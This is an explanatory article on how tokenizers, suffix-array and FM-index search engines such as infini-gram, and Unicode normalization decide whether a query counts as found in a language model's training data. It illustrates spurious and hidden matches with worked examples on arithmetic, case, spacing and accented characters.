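# How tokenization and text normalization change whether a string is found in a language model's training data

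## Why researchers search training data, and what counts as a match

A large language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, called its training corpus. Some of the text it later writes also appears in that corpus word for word. When a model answers "7+5=12", or finishes a sentence exactly as a published book does, it may have retrieved the text, reproducing a string from its training, or it may have computed the answer by a procedure that would have worked just as well on a sum or sentence missing from the corpus.

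Researchers with access to the corpus often search it to try to decide between the two. The results depend on the search software's rules for matching text, including how it handles capital letters, spaces and number formats, and how it splits text into units.

A model's output alone doesn't show whether the model memorized it or worked it out. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out that a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen the equation before, and that the right prompt can make a model produce almost any string. A model can also combine recall with computation. To add 117 and 5, it might recall that 7 and 5 make 12 and then work out the carry. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) treats memory as the foundation from which generalization emerges. If that is right, many outputs may not be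 clearly one or the other.

### What people hope to learn from a search

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) give privacy, copyright and safety as reasons to ask whether a text was in the training data. Someone may want to know whether a model leaks private records, whether its developer used copyrighted works, or whether an attempt to remove harmful material succeeded. Scientists who study how models reason use the same tools to find out where an ability comes from.

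*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool, from the Allen Institute for AI. It highlights the parts of a model's answer that occur verbatim in that model's training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, whose training data are public, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents and returns a result in about four and a half seconds. The developers chose verbatim matching as "the most direct connection between LM outputs and the training data". In one example, the model correctly solved a combinatorics problem from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. The tool found one step of the solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, in the post-training data (the smaller, curated material that developers use after the main training run).

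Such a hit does not establish whether the model copied the step or worked it out, and neither does a miss. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found few of the study's longer addition problems in a model's public post-training data, but warns that this does not rule out exposure in earlier training or learned arithmetic patterns.

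A *corpus match* is an occurrence of the query in the searched text, under a stated rule for what counts as the same. A *match verdict* is the conclusion someone draws from the search about whether the text was in the training data. Whether the model retrieved or computed its answer is a separate question.

### Tokens and how tokenizers make them

Language models and some of the largest search tools work on numbers rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into *tokens*, which may be words, parts of words, characters or bytes, and replaces each with a number. The search engine infini-gram, which OLMoTrace is built on, also tokenizes each query and finds only occurrences that begin and end at token boundaries.

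Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted this method from data compression so that a translation system with a fixed vocabulary could handle unfamiliar words. The algorithm starts with single characters and a symbol marking the end of each word. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this for as many rounds as the designer chooses.

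Their toy dictionary has four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". Four merges come out of it, in this order:

1. r and · become r·
2. l and o become lo
3. lo and w become low
4. e and r· become er·

To tokenize a word, the program replays the merges. The word "lower" is not in the dictionary. It starts as l, o, w, e, r, · and becomes two tokens, "low" and "er·", after all four merges. Where a word is cut depends on frequencies in the text the tokenizer learned from, so tokenizers that learned from different texts can cut the same word in different places.

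Newer tokenizers tend to mark the start of a word instead of its end. Kudo and Richardson (2018), in *SentencePiece*, presented a widely used program that treats a space as a character and writes it as "▁". Most models designed mainly for English also put a "▁" before the first word of a text, so that a word gets the same token there as in the middle. *Yi* (2024), the technical report on a family of 01.AI's models, explains that the developers left out this extra mark because it does not help with sentences that open with a quotation mark and they saw no benefit in Chinese.

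A short phrase shows the whole procedure. Kudo (2026), in *SentencePiece Python Wrapper*, gives the output for "This is a test" under a small vocabulary of 1,000 pieces. (An algorithm other than byte-pair encoding chose the pieces, but the output has the same form.) The program first rewrites the phrase as "▁This▁is▁a▁test". It then cuts this into six tokens:

| Token | ▁This | ▁is | ▁a | ▁ | t | est |
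|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 284 | 47 | 11 | 4 | 15 | 400 |

The letters "is" occur twice in the phrase, once inside "This" and once as a word. But the tokenizer turns the query "is" into "▁is", token number 47, which occurs once. That count is right for someone looking for the word, but someone looking for the letters misses the occurrence inside "This" and gets no warning.

A fixed vocabulary cannot hold every character people type. A tokenizer with *byte fallback* represents a character that has no token of its own by its bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding for text on computers, using one token per byte. The emoji 😀 then becomes four tokens, for the bytes F0, 9F, 98 and 80. Without the fallback, all such characters would share a single "unknown" token, and a search could not distinguish them.

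### Same tokens, same characters, same content

A "match" can mean that two pieces of text have the same token sequence, the same character string, or the same content, meaning that they state the same thing. The same string can have different tokens. SentencePiece, for example, has an option that varies how it splits text during training, so "New York" may become "▁New", "▁York" one time and "▁New", "▁Y", "o", "r", "k" the next. Different strings can also have the same tokens. In Kudo's examples, SentencePiece reduces a double space to a single one before splitting the text, so you can't tell from the tokens which spacing the original had.

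The gaps are easy to see in arithmetic. According to *Tokenization counts* (2024), the Llama 1 and 2 tokenizer gives every digit its own token, while the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tokenizer splits numbers from the left into groups of up to three digits. We can check whether each of four texts contains the query "7+5=12", ignoring any "▁" at the start of the query.

| Text in the corpus | Same tokens, one digit each | Same tokens, groups of three | Same characters | Same content |
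|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7+5=12 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 117+5=122 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 7 + 5 = 12 | no | no | no | yes |
| seven plus five is twelve | no | no | no | yes |

The equation "117+5=122" contains the characters of the query but concerns a different sum. Counting it produces a *spurious match*, an occurrence that does not express what the researcher wanted to find. Tokenizing digits in groups of three prevents this match, because "117" and "122" are then single tokens and the search cannot begin or end inside them. With single-digit tokens, keeping a "▁" at the start of the query would also prevent it, because the 7 in "117" follows a 1 rather than a "▁".

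The last two rows are *hidden matches*, where the text is in the corpus but the search misses it because someone wrote it differently or a tokenizer split it differently. Hidden and spurious matches both occur when two strings match at one level (tokens, characters or content) but not at another. In a spurious match, the tokens or characters match but the content differs. The right level to compare depends on the purpose. For a copyright claim, the exact wording may matter most, whereas for a study of arithmetic, it usually matters whether the training data included the sum in any form.

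Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, measured all three levels in one study of what the Pythia models had memorized. They counted exact copies of 32-token windows. They also counted sequences that a separate model judged similar in meaning and, among these, the ones whose opening characters differed only slightly. This last count includes identical text that was tokenized differently.

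A model can memorize a sequence even when its exact tokens are rare in the corpus. Copies of the same string that are tokenized differently don't seem to explain this, because a rare token sequence was less likely to be memorized if it was a variant tokenization of a common string. Such a copy therefore does not simply count as one more copy for the model, and a search that ignores tokenization also loses information.

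### From a count to a claim about the model

A search of the training data can't establish on its own whether a model computed an answer or retrieved it. Yet people infer that the model computed the answer when the search finds no match, and that it retrieved the answer when the search finds one.

Researchers can't conclude that a model computed its output just because a search found no match, since the search may have missed one. There is direct evidence that missed matches can be enough for a model to reproduce a text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and collected 151,598 sequences of 50 tokens whose second half it reproduced exactly when given the first. They deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch, but up to about 40% of the deleted sequences still came out word for word. They then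 checked a few of these at random and found close variants of each one in the corpus.

A much stricter filter, which removed any passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with a listed sequence, reduced the figure to about 1%. The remaining cases tended to be predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which can fairly be described as "computed". So a miss is consistent with either explanation, and the proportions depend on the rule for what counts as a match.

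The same team also created hidden matches deliberately. They took recent texts that were very unlikely to be in the models' original training data, randomly changed the case of letters to make up to 2,000 garbled versions of each, and briefly trained existing models on these versions. Changing the case leaves the words readable to a person but changes most of the tokens. After this training, the models could often reproduce the original text almost exactly, although searching the added data for any reasonably long run of the original's tokens would have found nothing.

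Inferring from a match that the model retrieved the text has a different weakness, because the inference can be wrong even when the match is real. Liu, Blanton and colleagues themselves warn against treating the documents that OLMoTrace finds as causes of the model's output. Some matches occur by chance, especially short ones. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tightens its measure of memorization to exclude first short chance matches, then code and boilerplate, then duplicated text. Some text is also so regular that a model can continue it without having stored it, which Prashanth and colleagues call "reconstruction". Their main cases are repeated phrases and incrementing numbers, and they note that a model can reproduce such a sequence perfectly even if it never appeared in training.

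Arithmetic belongs here as well. Morris and colleagues imagine a training document that asks for 2<sup>100</sup> and gives the answer, a number of 31 digits. A model that later prints those digits may have stored them, or it may be able to multiply. Their way of separating the two is to ask how much better the trained model predicts the text than a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the data. For a text *x*, the estimate of what they name unintended memorization comes to

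max(0, log<sub>2</sub> [*p*<sub>model</sub>(*x*) / *p*<sub>reference</sub>(*x*)]) bits,

where each *p* is the probability that a model assigns to the text. Suppose the trained model is nearly certain of all 31 digits. Against a reference that can only guess digits at random, the measure gives about 103 bits, a little over three for each digit. Against a reference that can do the multiplication, it gives almost nothing. The document is in the corpus in both cases, and a search would return the same hit. To tell the cases apart takes the probabilities from two models, which the corpus does not contain.

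## How a search index turns a query into a count

A corpus search returns a count and usually the documents that contain the query. Reading a trillion tokens for every query would take too long, so a search engine builds an *index* in advance, a data structure that lets it find matches without reading the whole corpus. How the engine builds the index also determines what counts as a match.

The classical index is a table of every n-gram in the corpus with its count. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) report that a table of all five-token runs would take 28 terabytes for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, and that such tables grow almost exponentially as the runs get longer. Their system, *Infini-gram*, instead uses a *suffix array*, which can handle queries of any length.

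### Building the index and looking up a phrase

Suppose a corpus has two documents, "a cat saw a bat" and "a cat ran off", and a tokenizer turns each word into one token. The engine tokenizes both documents and joins them into one sequence, with a separator (written "/" here) between them. It then keeps only the token numbers.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
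| Token | ▁a | ▁cat | ▁saw | ▁a | ▁bat | / | ▁a | ▁cat | ▁ran | ▁off |
| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

A *suffix* is everything from one position to the end of the sequence, so this corpus has ten suffixes. The engine sorts them by their first number, then by their second, and so on, like words in a dictionary.

| Rank | Starts at position | Suffix begins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ▁a ▁cat ▁saw … |
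| 1 | 6 | ▁a ▁cat ▁ran … |
| 2 | 3 | ▁a ▁bat / … |
| 3 | 1 | ▁cat ▁saw ▁a … |
| 4 | 7 | ▁cat ▁ran ▁off |
| 5 | 2 | ▁saw ▁a ▁bat … |
| 6 | 4 | ▁bat / ▁a … |
| 7 | 8 | ▁ran ▁off |
| 8 | 9 | ▁off |
| 9 | 5 | / ▁a ▁cat … |

The suffix array is the middle column: 0, 6, 3, 1, 7, 2, 4, 8, 9, 5. There is no need to store the suffixes themselves, because each position points back into the token sequence, where the engine can read the rest. (Infini-gram sorts by the stored bytes of each number, which gives a different order but the same groups.)

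When someone searches for "a cat", the tokenizer turns the query into 1, 2. Because the suffixes are sorted, all those that begin with 1, 2 are next to each other, here at ranks 0 and 1. The engine finds the two edges of this block by binary search. For each edge, it checks the middle of the list to determine which half contains the edge, then repeats with that half. The count is the size of the block, which is 2.

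Finding each edge of the range of matching entries takes at most four lookups in an index of ten entries and about 41 in an index of 1.4 trillion. Query length hardly affects the speed, because comparing a long run of numbers is quick compared with fetching data from a disk. On RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the data behind Meta's first LLaMA models, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. Liu, Min and colleagues found roughly the same speed for queries of up to 1,000 tokens.

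An example in Infini-gram's *Python Package* shows the same subtraction on real text. It searches the validation set of the Pile, an open collection of training text, for "natural language processing". The query becomes the tokens 5613, 4086 and 9068. The engine returns a block that starts at rank 365,362,993 and ends just before rank 365,363,069, and the difference is 76 occurrences. Any rank in the block can be traced to its position, and from there to the document.

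Adding a token to the end of a query never enlarges its block. "Natural language" occurs 257 times in the same corpus, and its block contains the 76 occurrences of the longer phrase. "I love natural language" does not occur. An empty query returns 393,769,120, the number of tokens in the corpus, because every suffix matches it.

The index stores each token number in two bytes, which allow 65,536 different values. The separator uses one of them, so the tokenizer's vocabulary can have at most 65,535 entries, the limit given in Infini-gram's *Indexing Custom Datasets*. The index also stores a five-byte pointer for each token, bringing the total to seven bytes per token. Five bytes can address about 550 billion tokens, so the developers split larger corpora into parts, search each part and add up the counts.

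Counts from separate collections can also be added, provided the collections don't overlap and went through the same tokenizer. For example, the online index for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct has 4,610,629,088,477 tokens, which is exactly the sum of three indexes that anyone can download: one for most of the web text, one for the rest of the main training data, and one for the later training stages. A search of only one of these indexes covers only part of the model's training data.

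### Only from one token boundary to another

Every entry in infini-gram's suffix array points to the start of a token, so a match can't begin in the middle of one. The query consists of whole tokens, so a match can't end in the middle of one either.

Infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the guide to the public search service, uses the query "a" as an example. The engine counts the token "▁a", which is roughly the word "a", and ignores the letter "a" inside other words. For the guide's main example, "University of Washington", the tokenizer produces "▁University", "▁of" and "▁Washington", and the engine finds this sequence 2,349,754 times in RedPajama.

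That count misses some occurrences of the phrase. In "(University of Washington)", the U follows a bracket instead of a space, so the text has no "▁University" token there and the engine skips it. The response lists the tokens the engine searched for, so users can notice such problems. The Python package accepts only token IDs, so its users have to tokenize the query themselves with the tokenizer used to build the index.

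The toy corpus shows how large the difference can be:

| Query | Tokens searched for | Token count | Character count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | ▁a ▁cat | 2 | 2 |
| a | ▁a | 3 | 8 |
| at | ▁at | 0 | 3 |
| a c | ▁a ▁c | 0 | 2 |

The letters "at" occur three times in the corpus, twice in "cat" and once in "bat", but never as a separate word. The zero for "a c" is probably a mistake, because someone who types half a word isn't looking only for places where the word ends there.

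### Why the token count is never the larger one

In all four rows, the token count is at most as large as the character count. This holds for every query if the tokenizer is lossless, meaning that it can turn the tokens back into the exact original text:

*count*<sub>tokens</sub>(*q*) ≤ *count*<sub>characters</sub>(*q*)

A character search for a query finds at least as many matches as a token search. Each token stands for a fixed piece of text, and joining the pieces gives back the document. Wherever the query's tokens occur in the corpus, the text there spells out the query, so every token match is also a character match. Token matches that start at different tokens start at different characters, so no two of them correspond to the same character match.

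A character search used to check this on real data has to count overlapping occurrences. With one token per digit, the query "11" occurs twice in "111", but many programming languages have a text-counting function that would report only one occurrence because it resumes searching after the end of each match. The search should also use the query as typed, without a leading space, because the "▁" before a document's first word may not stand for a real space.

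The inequality can fail if the tokenizer is lossy. If SentencePiece has reduced double spaces to single ones, a token search for "a cat" also counts copies typed with two spaces, which an exact character search would not count. The same can happen when unfamiliar characters share one "unknown" token.

For a lossless tokenizer, a positive count proves that the string occurs in the corpus at least that many times, but a count of zero doesn't prove that the string is absent. For example, the characters of "University of Wash" occur in all 2,349,754 places where the search matched "University of Washington". A token search for the shorter string misses all of them because the text there contains the single token "▁Washington", which the tokens of "University of Wash" can't match.

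Researchers looking for long texts often search for a piece of fixed length, such as the first 50 characters, which often accidentally ends in the middle of a token. Cutting after a complete word is safer, though the word may still be tokenized differently when a letter or punctuation mark follows it.

The inequality also doesn't depend on meaning. "A cat saw a bat" adds one to the count for "bat" whether the bat is an animal or a piece of sports equipment. The spurious match of "7+5=12" inside "117+5=122" also satisfies the inequality, since the string does occur there. A count can therefore leave out some occurrences that the researcher wanted and include others that are irrelevant. A small total doesn't show how many errors of each kind went into it.

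### Combining terms with AND and OR

A single infini-gram query finds only one exact sequence. Users can join queries with OR to search for several phrasings, or with AND to search for two terms with unknown text between them. OR binds more tightly than AND, the opposite of the usual convention in logic, so "natural language processing OR artificial intelligence AND deep learning" matches text where either of the first two phrases occurs near "deep learning".

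For AND, the engine has to look up where each term occurs and check which occurrences are close together. By default, neighbouring terms may be at most 100 tokens apart, and users of the online service can set this limit anywhere from 1 to 1,000. Infini-gram's developers give these counts for the Pile validation set:

| Query | Largest distance | Count |
|---|---|---|
| natural language processing | – | 76 |
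| natural language processing OR artificial intelligence | – | 499 |
| natural language processing AND deep learning | 100 tokens | 6 |
| natural language processing AND deep learning | 1,000 tokens | 14 |
| (natural language processing OR artificial intelligence) AND deep learning | 100 tokens | 19 |

Widening the window raised the third count from 6 to 14. A low count for two terms may only mean that they tend to appear in different paragraphs of the same document. The tokenizer also affects how much text the window covers, because the engine measures distance in tokens. A 31-digit number fills 31 of the 100 tokens if each digit is one token, but only 11 if the tokenizer groups digits in threes. The same pair of terms may therefore fall inside the window in one index and outside it in another.

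Common terms cause a more serious problem. If a term has more than 50,000 matches, the engine estimates the total from a random sample of them. The online service lets users raise this threshold to 500,000, and the Python package has no fixed upper limit. Infini-gram's developers warn that a search for two ordinary words, such as "birds AND oil", may return zero because of the sampling.

Suppose, for example, that two words occur 50 million times each and appear close together 10,000 times. If the engine keeps 50,000 random occurrences of each word, each occurrence has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled. If the two samples are independent, the chance that both members of a given pair are sampled is one in a million. On average, the samples will contain 0.01 of the 10,000 pairs, so the engine will nearly always report that there are none. If one pair is sampled, scaling it up gives an estimate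 of a million, 100 times too high.

The estimates can be far off even when the terms are less common. In the Pile validation set, "this" occurs 739,845 times and "that" 1,866,317 times. The developers found that the two words occur near each other exactly 480,107 times by setting the threshold to two million, above the count of either word. With the default threshold, the engine estimated 982,128, about twice the true number. With a threshold of 500,000, it estimated 430,527.

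Each response has an "approx" field that is true when the count is an estimate. If a search returns zero and this field is true, the terms may still occur together thousands of times. Counts for a single sequence are always exact for the tokens the engine looked for.

### Searching bytes instead of tokens

A suffix array does not require tokens; computer scientists first designed it to find strings of characters inside longer strings. Tokenizing the text mainly saves space, and the token-boundary rule is a side effect. An array over single bytes needs a five-byte pointer for every byte of text, so the array and the text together take six times the size of the corpus. For the Pile's training set, which has 1.31 terabytes of text, that would be nearly 8 terabytes. The same text comes to about 383 billion Llama-2 tokens, and at seven bytes per token the index takes 2.7 terabytes.

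*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a compressed structure called an FM-index, which bioinformaticians often use to search genomes. It builds the index on the text's UTF-8 bytes and separates documents with a byte that UTF-8 never uses. For the Pile's training set, the index takes 0.59 terabytes, which is less than half the size of the text and less than a quarter the size of infini-gram's index.

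The FM-index also relies on sorted suffixes, but it stores the character that comes *before* each one. Here is the word "banana", with "#" marking its end and sorting before all letters:

| Rank | Suffix | Character before it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | # | a |
| 1 | a# | n |
| 2 | ana# | n |
| 3 | anana# | b |
| 4 | banana# | # |
| 5 | na# | a |
| 6 | nana# | a |

To count "ana", the engine reads the query backwards:

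1. Suffixes that begin with the last letter, "a", are at ranks 1 to 3.
2. An "n" comes before two of these, at ranks 1 and 2. So "na" occurs twice, and the suffixes that begin with it are at ranks 5 and 6.
3. An "a" comes before both of those. So "ana" also occurs twice, at ranks 2 and 3.

The result is a block of suffixes whose size is the count, as in infini-gram. The engine can find each new block from the last column alone, by counting how often a letter appears above a given row. This column is easier to compress than the full suffix array, and the engine can reconstruct the original text from it, so it doesn't need to store the text separately.

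With this design, a query can begin and end at any character. In the toy corpus, "at" would have a count of 3 and "a c" a count of 2, as in the character column of the earlier table. "University of Wash" would match every "University of Washington", including those after an opening bracket.

Infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* also uses the university's name as an example, with 893,632 occurrences in Common Crawl's web pages from January 2025 and 3,202,538 in DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web text. Both tools index DCLM-baseline and the Pile, and their document counts match for each corpus, so running the same query through both tools on either corpus shows how many occurrences infini-gram misses because of token boundaries. Infini-gram's count of 2,349,754 can't be used for this comparison because it comes from RedPajama.

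The smaller index makes searches slower. Infini-gram mini processes a query one byte at a time, and each step needs several reads from scattered places on disk. On the Pile's training set, Xu and colleagues measured an average of 0.1 seconds for a 10-byte query and 4.8 seconds for a 1,000-byte query. On DCLM-baseline, which is much larger and split into 25 parts, the longer query took about 25 seconds. Showing the text around a match is also slow, because the engine has to rebuild it character by character. A 3,000-character passage from DCLM-baseline took 4.5 seconds.

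Infini-gram mini also doesn't support AND or OR queries. A search for two terms near each other requires the position of every match, but the FM-index keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array. To locate any other match, the engine has to step backwards through the text until it reaches a stored entry. This works for displaying a few documents, but Xu and colleagues consider it impractical for every match of a common term. A researcher still needs infini-gram or another tool to find a sum whose parts appear in different places in a sentence.

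Searching bytes also makes some false matches more likely. The query "a" counts every letter "a" in the corpus, and "7+5=12" matches inside "117+5=122" regardless of how a tokenizer would split the digits. Adding a space before the 7 excludes this match, but the search then misses the sum wherever it follows a bracket or starts a line.

The remaining errors come from differences in the text itself. The engine compares bytes exactly, so "university of washington" does not match the capitalized name, and neither does the name with two spaces between the words. Even text that looks identical can differ, because "é" may be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent mark, and a search for one form misses the other. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their search for test questions in web text may have missed copies with small differences like these.

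## Capital letters, spaces, line breaks and Unicode characters

Two copies of a sentence can look the same and still differ in their bytes. One may have a line break where the other has a space, or a curly apostrophe where the other has a straight one. Any such difference can cause an exact search for one copy to miss the other.

### Capital letters

UTF-8 stores "A" and "a" as different bytes (41 and 61 in hexadecimal), so a byte search for "the cat" misses "The cat" at the start of a sentence. A token search misses it too, since most tokenizers have separate tokens for "the" and "The". Infini-gram's web page has a notice that queries are case-sensitive.

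Hugging Face's *test tokenizer 0*, a file for checking a tokenizer's output, includes these four lines:

| Text | Token numbers |
|---|---|
| Hello world | 9906, 1917 |
| Hello World | 9906, 4435 |
| Hello world, after a space | 22691, 1917 |
| Hello World, after a space | 22691, 4435 |

A token search for the first line finds none of the other three. A byte search for "Hello world" would also find the third line, because a leading space does not change the phrase's bytes. Words in all capitals are often harder to match than either form here, because they are rarer and a tokenizer tends to cut them into more pieces. A heading in capitals may not share a single token with the same words in a paragraph.

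Some older tools avoided the problem by discarding case. Microsoft's *The messy business of tokenization* describes a web n-gram service that converted all its text to one case and removed nearly all punctuation, except in a few names such as "c++" and "c#". As a result, "US" and "us" share one count that can't be split afterwards.

### The character before the phrase

Most of infini-gram's public indexes use the Llama-2 tokenizer, which puts a "▁" before the first word of a text. In *LlamaTests.cs*, a test file for Microsoft's version of the Llama tokenizer, "Hello, world!" becomes "▁Hello", ",", "▁world" and "!".

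A query gets the same mark, so someone who types "world" searches for "▁world", and the result depends on what precedes the word in the corpus:

| Where "world" stands in the corpus | Token there | Found? |
|---|---|---|
| after a space | ▁world | yes |
| at the very start of a document | ▁world | yes |
| at the start of a later line | world | no |
| after an opening bracket | world | no |
| after an opening quotation mark | world | no |

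The result in the third row depends on the tokenizer. According to AI21's *Special tokens and whitespaces*, the company's tokenizer adds a space at the start of each line, so an index built with it would find the word there.

In a longer phrase, only the first token has this problem, but one wrong token is enough to lose the match. Infini-gram accepts a list of token IDs in place of text, so users can find the last three rows with a second query that starts with "world" instead of "▁world". That query may also match "underworld" if the tokenizer splits the word before the "w", so the documents matched by a short query need checking.

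A space at the end of a query causes a bigger problem. In the test file's tokenizer, a single space on its own is token 220, but the space in "Hello world" is part of token 1917, " world". The query "Hello" with a space after it becomes 9906, 220, and this sequence does not occur in "Hello world". The Llama-2 tokenizer turns a final space into a lone "▁", which in ordinary text appears mostly before a second space or a digit. So if the search software doesn't strip the space, the query may return a small count, which is less likely than a zero to make anyone suspect an error.

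### Searching for a diagnosis in several spellings

In *Counting Clues*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how many medical exam questions one could answer from word counts alone, so they needed counts that didn't depend on case or position. For each of 719 questions, GPT-4o extracted five clinical concepts, such as "double vision", from the patient's description. The researchers used Infini-gram to count how often each concept occurs within 1,000 tokens of each possible diagnosis, then ranked the diagnoses with a simple formula that treats the concepts as independent evidence. With counts from Dolma, an open training corpus, the top-ranked diagnosis was correct 46.7% of the time. OLMo Instruct 7B, which was trained on Dolma, scored 44.1%, and guessing would give 20%.

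Because infini-gram tokenizes before it searches, the team expanded each diagnosis and concept into these forms and joined them with OR:

1. the original text
2. the text in lower case
3. the text with its first letter capitalized
4. each of these three again, with a space in front

After removing duplicates, most terms had four forms. The original "Multiple sclerosis", for example, is the same as its capitalized form. Terms with capitals inside them, such as "Guillain-Barré syndrome", can have more than four. Infini-gram allows at most four terms in an OR group, so Jia and colleagues split longer lists into several groups. For a single term, they added up the groups' counts. For a diagnosis near a concept, they used inclusion–exclusion, which adds the counts and then subtracts the overlap to avoid counting a passage twice if it matches two groups.

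The case variants are necessary because disease names appear both mid-sentence and at the start of sentences. The variants with a space in front probably achieve less than the team intended. Both of their indexes use the Llama-2 tokenizer, which already puts a "▁" before a query that doesn't start with a space. Typing a space produces a second "▁", and that sequence matches mainly where two spaces precede the term, which the plain variant has already counted. Neither variant finds "multiple sclerosis" after a bracket or at the start of a line. The same variants would work as planned with a tokenizer that adds nothing to the start of a text, like the one in the "Hello world" table.

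The list also omits all-capital forms, "Guillain-Barre" without the accent, and the name with a longer dash instead of the hyphen. These omissions matter because the method compares diagnoses. "Polymyositis" has no accent or hyphen to vary, so its count probably misses a smaller share of its occurrences.

Differences in wording can matter even more. In one question, the concept "throbbing headache" never occurred near the correct diagnosis, "hypertensive emergency". Adding three synonyms, including "pounding headache", moved the correct answer from fourth place to first.

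### Double spaces and line breaks

Debian's *test-tokenizer-0.cpp*, another copy of the test file, gives a separate token to each of these stretches of blank space:

| Blank space | Token number |
|---|---|
| one space | 220 |
| two spaces | 256 |
| three spaces | 262 |
| one tab | 197 |
| one line break | 198 |
| two line breaks | 271 |
| three line breaks | 1432 |

The tokenizer encodes a single line break as token 198, but the empty line between two paragraphs as token 271 rather than two copies of 198. A query with a single line break therefore cannot match text with an empty line between the same words, even though two line breaks contain the bytes of one.

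Many people type two spaces after a full stop. A query with one space between sentences won't match such text, but a query that lies within one sentence is unaffected. In bytes, the corpus has 20 20 where the query has 20, and in Llama-2 tokens, it has an extra "▁" between the sentences. Tokenizers that reduce every run of spaces to one avoid this problem, but they also remove differences in indentation from computer code.

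Line breaks inside sentences affect far more queries. Plain-text books, old emails and text from PDF files often have a *hard* line break, one stored in the text itself, about every 70 characters. If a line ends after "University of", a line break (byte 0A, or 0D 0A in a file from Windows) replaces the space (byte 20) before "Washington". The tokens also change, since a line-break token appears and "▁Washington" loses its "▁".

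If a file's lines are 70 characters long, each holds about 12 words, so about one gap in 12 between words is a line break. A three-word phrase has two gaps, so a byte search would miss roughly one occurrence in six. A Llama-2 token search also misses the phrase when it starts a line, which raises the figure to about one in four. A 13-word sentence has 12 gaps, so nearly every copy in such a file contains a line break, and a search could return a count close to zero even if the sentence is in a hundred such files.

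### Quotation marks and apostrophes

Keyboards produce a straight apostrophe, the byte 27. Word processors and publishers usually replace it with a curly one, which takes three bytes, E2 80 99. "Don't" therefore has two common spellings, and a query that uses one misses text that uses the other in both kinds of search. Double quotation marks have three forms, because the curly style uses different characters for opening and closing. A researcher who copies a line of dialogue from an e-book usually gets curly marks, while many plain-text copies of the same book have straight ones.

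If a query leaves out the quotation marks around a passage, a byte search can still match the words between them. A token search with Llama-2 misses them because the tokenizer adds "▁" before the first word of the query, while the first word after the opening quotation mark in the text has no "▁".

### One accented letter, two byte sequences

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, often allows more than one way to write the same letter. UTF-8 stores "é" as C3 A9 when it is a single character, and as 65 CC 81 when it is a plain "e" followed by a *combining* acute accent, which is displayed over the letter before it. A byte search for "cafe" also finds "café" if the accent is separate, because the first four bytes are c, a, f, e.

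The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines standard forms to which a program can convert text before comparing it. Every conversion begins by taking composite characters apart and putting the accents in a fixed order. The order matters because a "q" with one dot above and one below can have its dots stored either way round. What happens next depends on the form:

- **NFD** stops there, with letters and accents separate.
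- **NFC** puts them back together wherever a single character exists for the combination.
- **NFKC** also replaces characters that differ mainly in appearance or layout with ordinary ones, then puts letters and accents together as NFC does.

The fourth form, NFKD, makes the same replacements as NFKC but leaves accents separate from their letters. *Normalizers*, a guide to Hugging Face's tokenizer software, shows NFKC replacing the single character "ﬁ" (a joined f and i) with two ordinary letters in the word "fine".

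These are the bytes before and after each conversion:

| Character | Original | NFC | NFD | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| é as one character | C3 A9 | C3 A9 | 65 CC 81 | C3 A9 |
| e plus accent | 65 CC 81 | C3 A9 | 65 CC 81 | C3 A9 |
| joined "ﬁ" | EF AC 81 | unchanged | unchanged | 66 69 |
| non-breaking space | C2 A0 | unchanged | unchanged | 20 |
| full-width "７" | EF BC 97 | unchanged | unchanged | 37 |
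| curly apostrophe | E2 80 99 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| zero-width space | E2 80 8B | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| minus sign "−" | E2 88 92 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

Any of the three forms makes the two versions of "é" equal if both the query and the corpus are converted to it. If only the query is converted, it matches only text that is already in the same form, which is most likely with NFC. The Unicode Consortium notes that much text is already in NFC, and that the web's standards body recommends it for all content. A query in NFD would miss most accented words on the web. Text in plain ASCII (unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation) doesn't change under any form.

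The normalization form also affects how many tokens a text has. *The African Language Tax* (2026), which compares how many tokens different languages need, converts all its text to NFC before counting. According to the paper, NFD could double the number of tokens in scripts with many accents. If the number doubled, a 100-token window in an infini-gram search for two terms near each other would cover about half as much text.

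### Invisible spaces, wide digits and the minus sign

A non-breaking space looks like an ordinary space but stops a program from ending the line there. Web pages contain many of them. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), the report on a Turkish language model, found them in 99% of the records in a collection of decisions from Turkey's Court of Cassation. In text like this, a search with ordinary spaces will miss some phrases in almost every document, though the share of phrases affected could be lower than 99%, and the collection may be unusual. NFKC normalization replaces the character with an ordinary space, but NFC leaves it unchanged.

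A zero-width space is an invisible character that marks where a line may break, for example inside a long web address. If one is inside "Washington", the word looks normal but has three extra bytes in the middle, and neither a byte search nor a token search for "Washington" will find it unless the character is removed first. The soft hyphen, which is visible only when a word breaks at the end of a line, causes the same problem. No Unicode normalization form removes either character.

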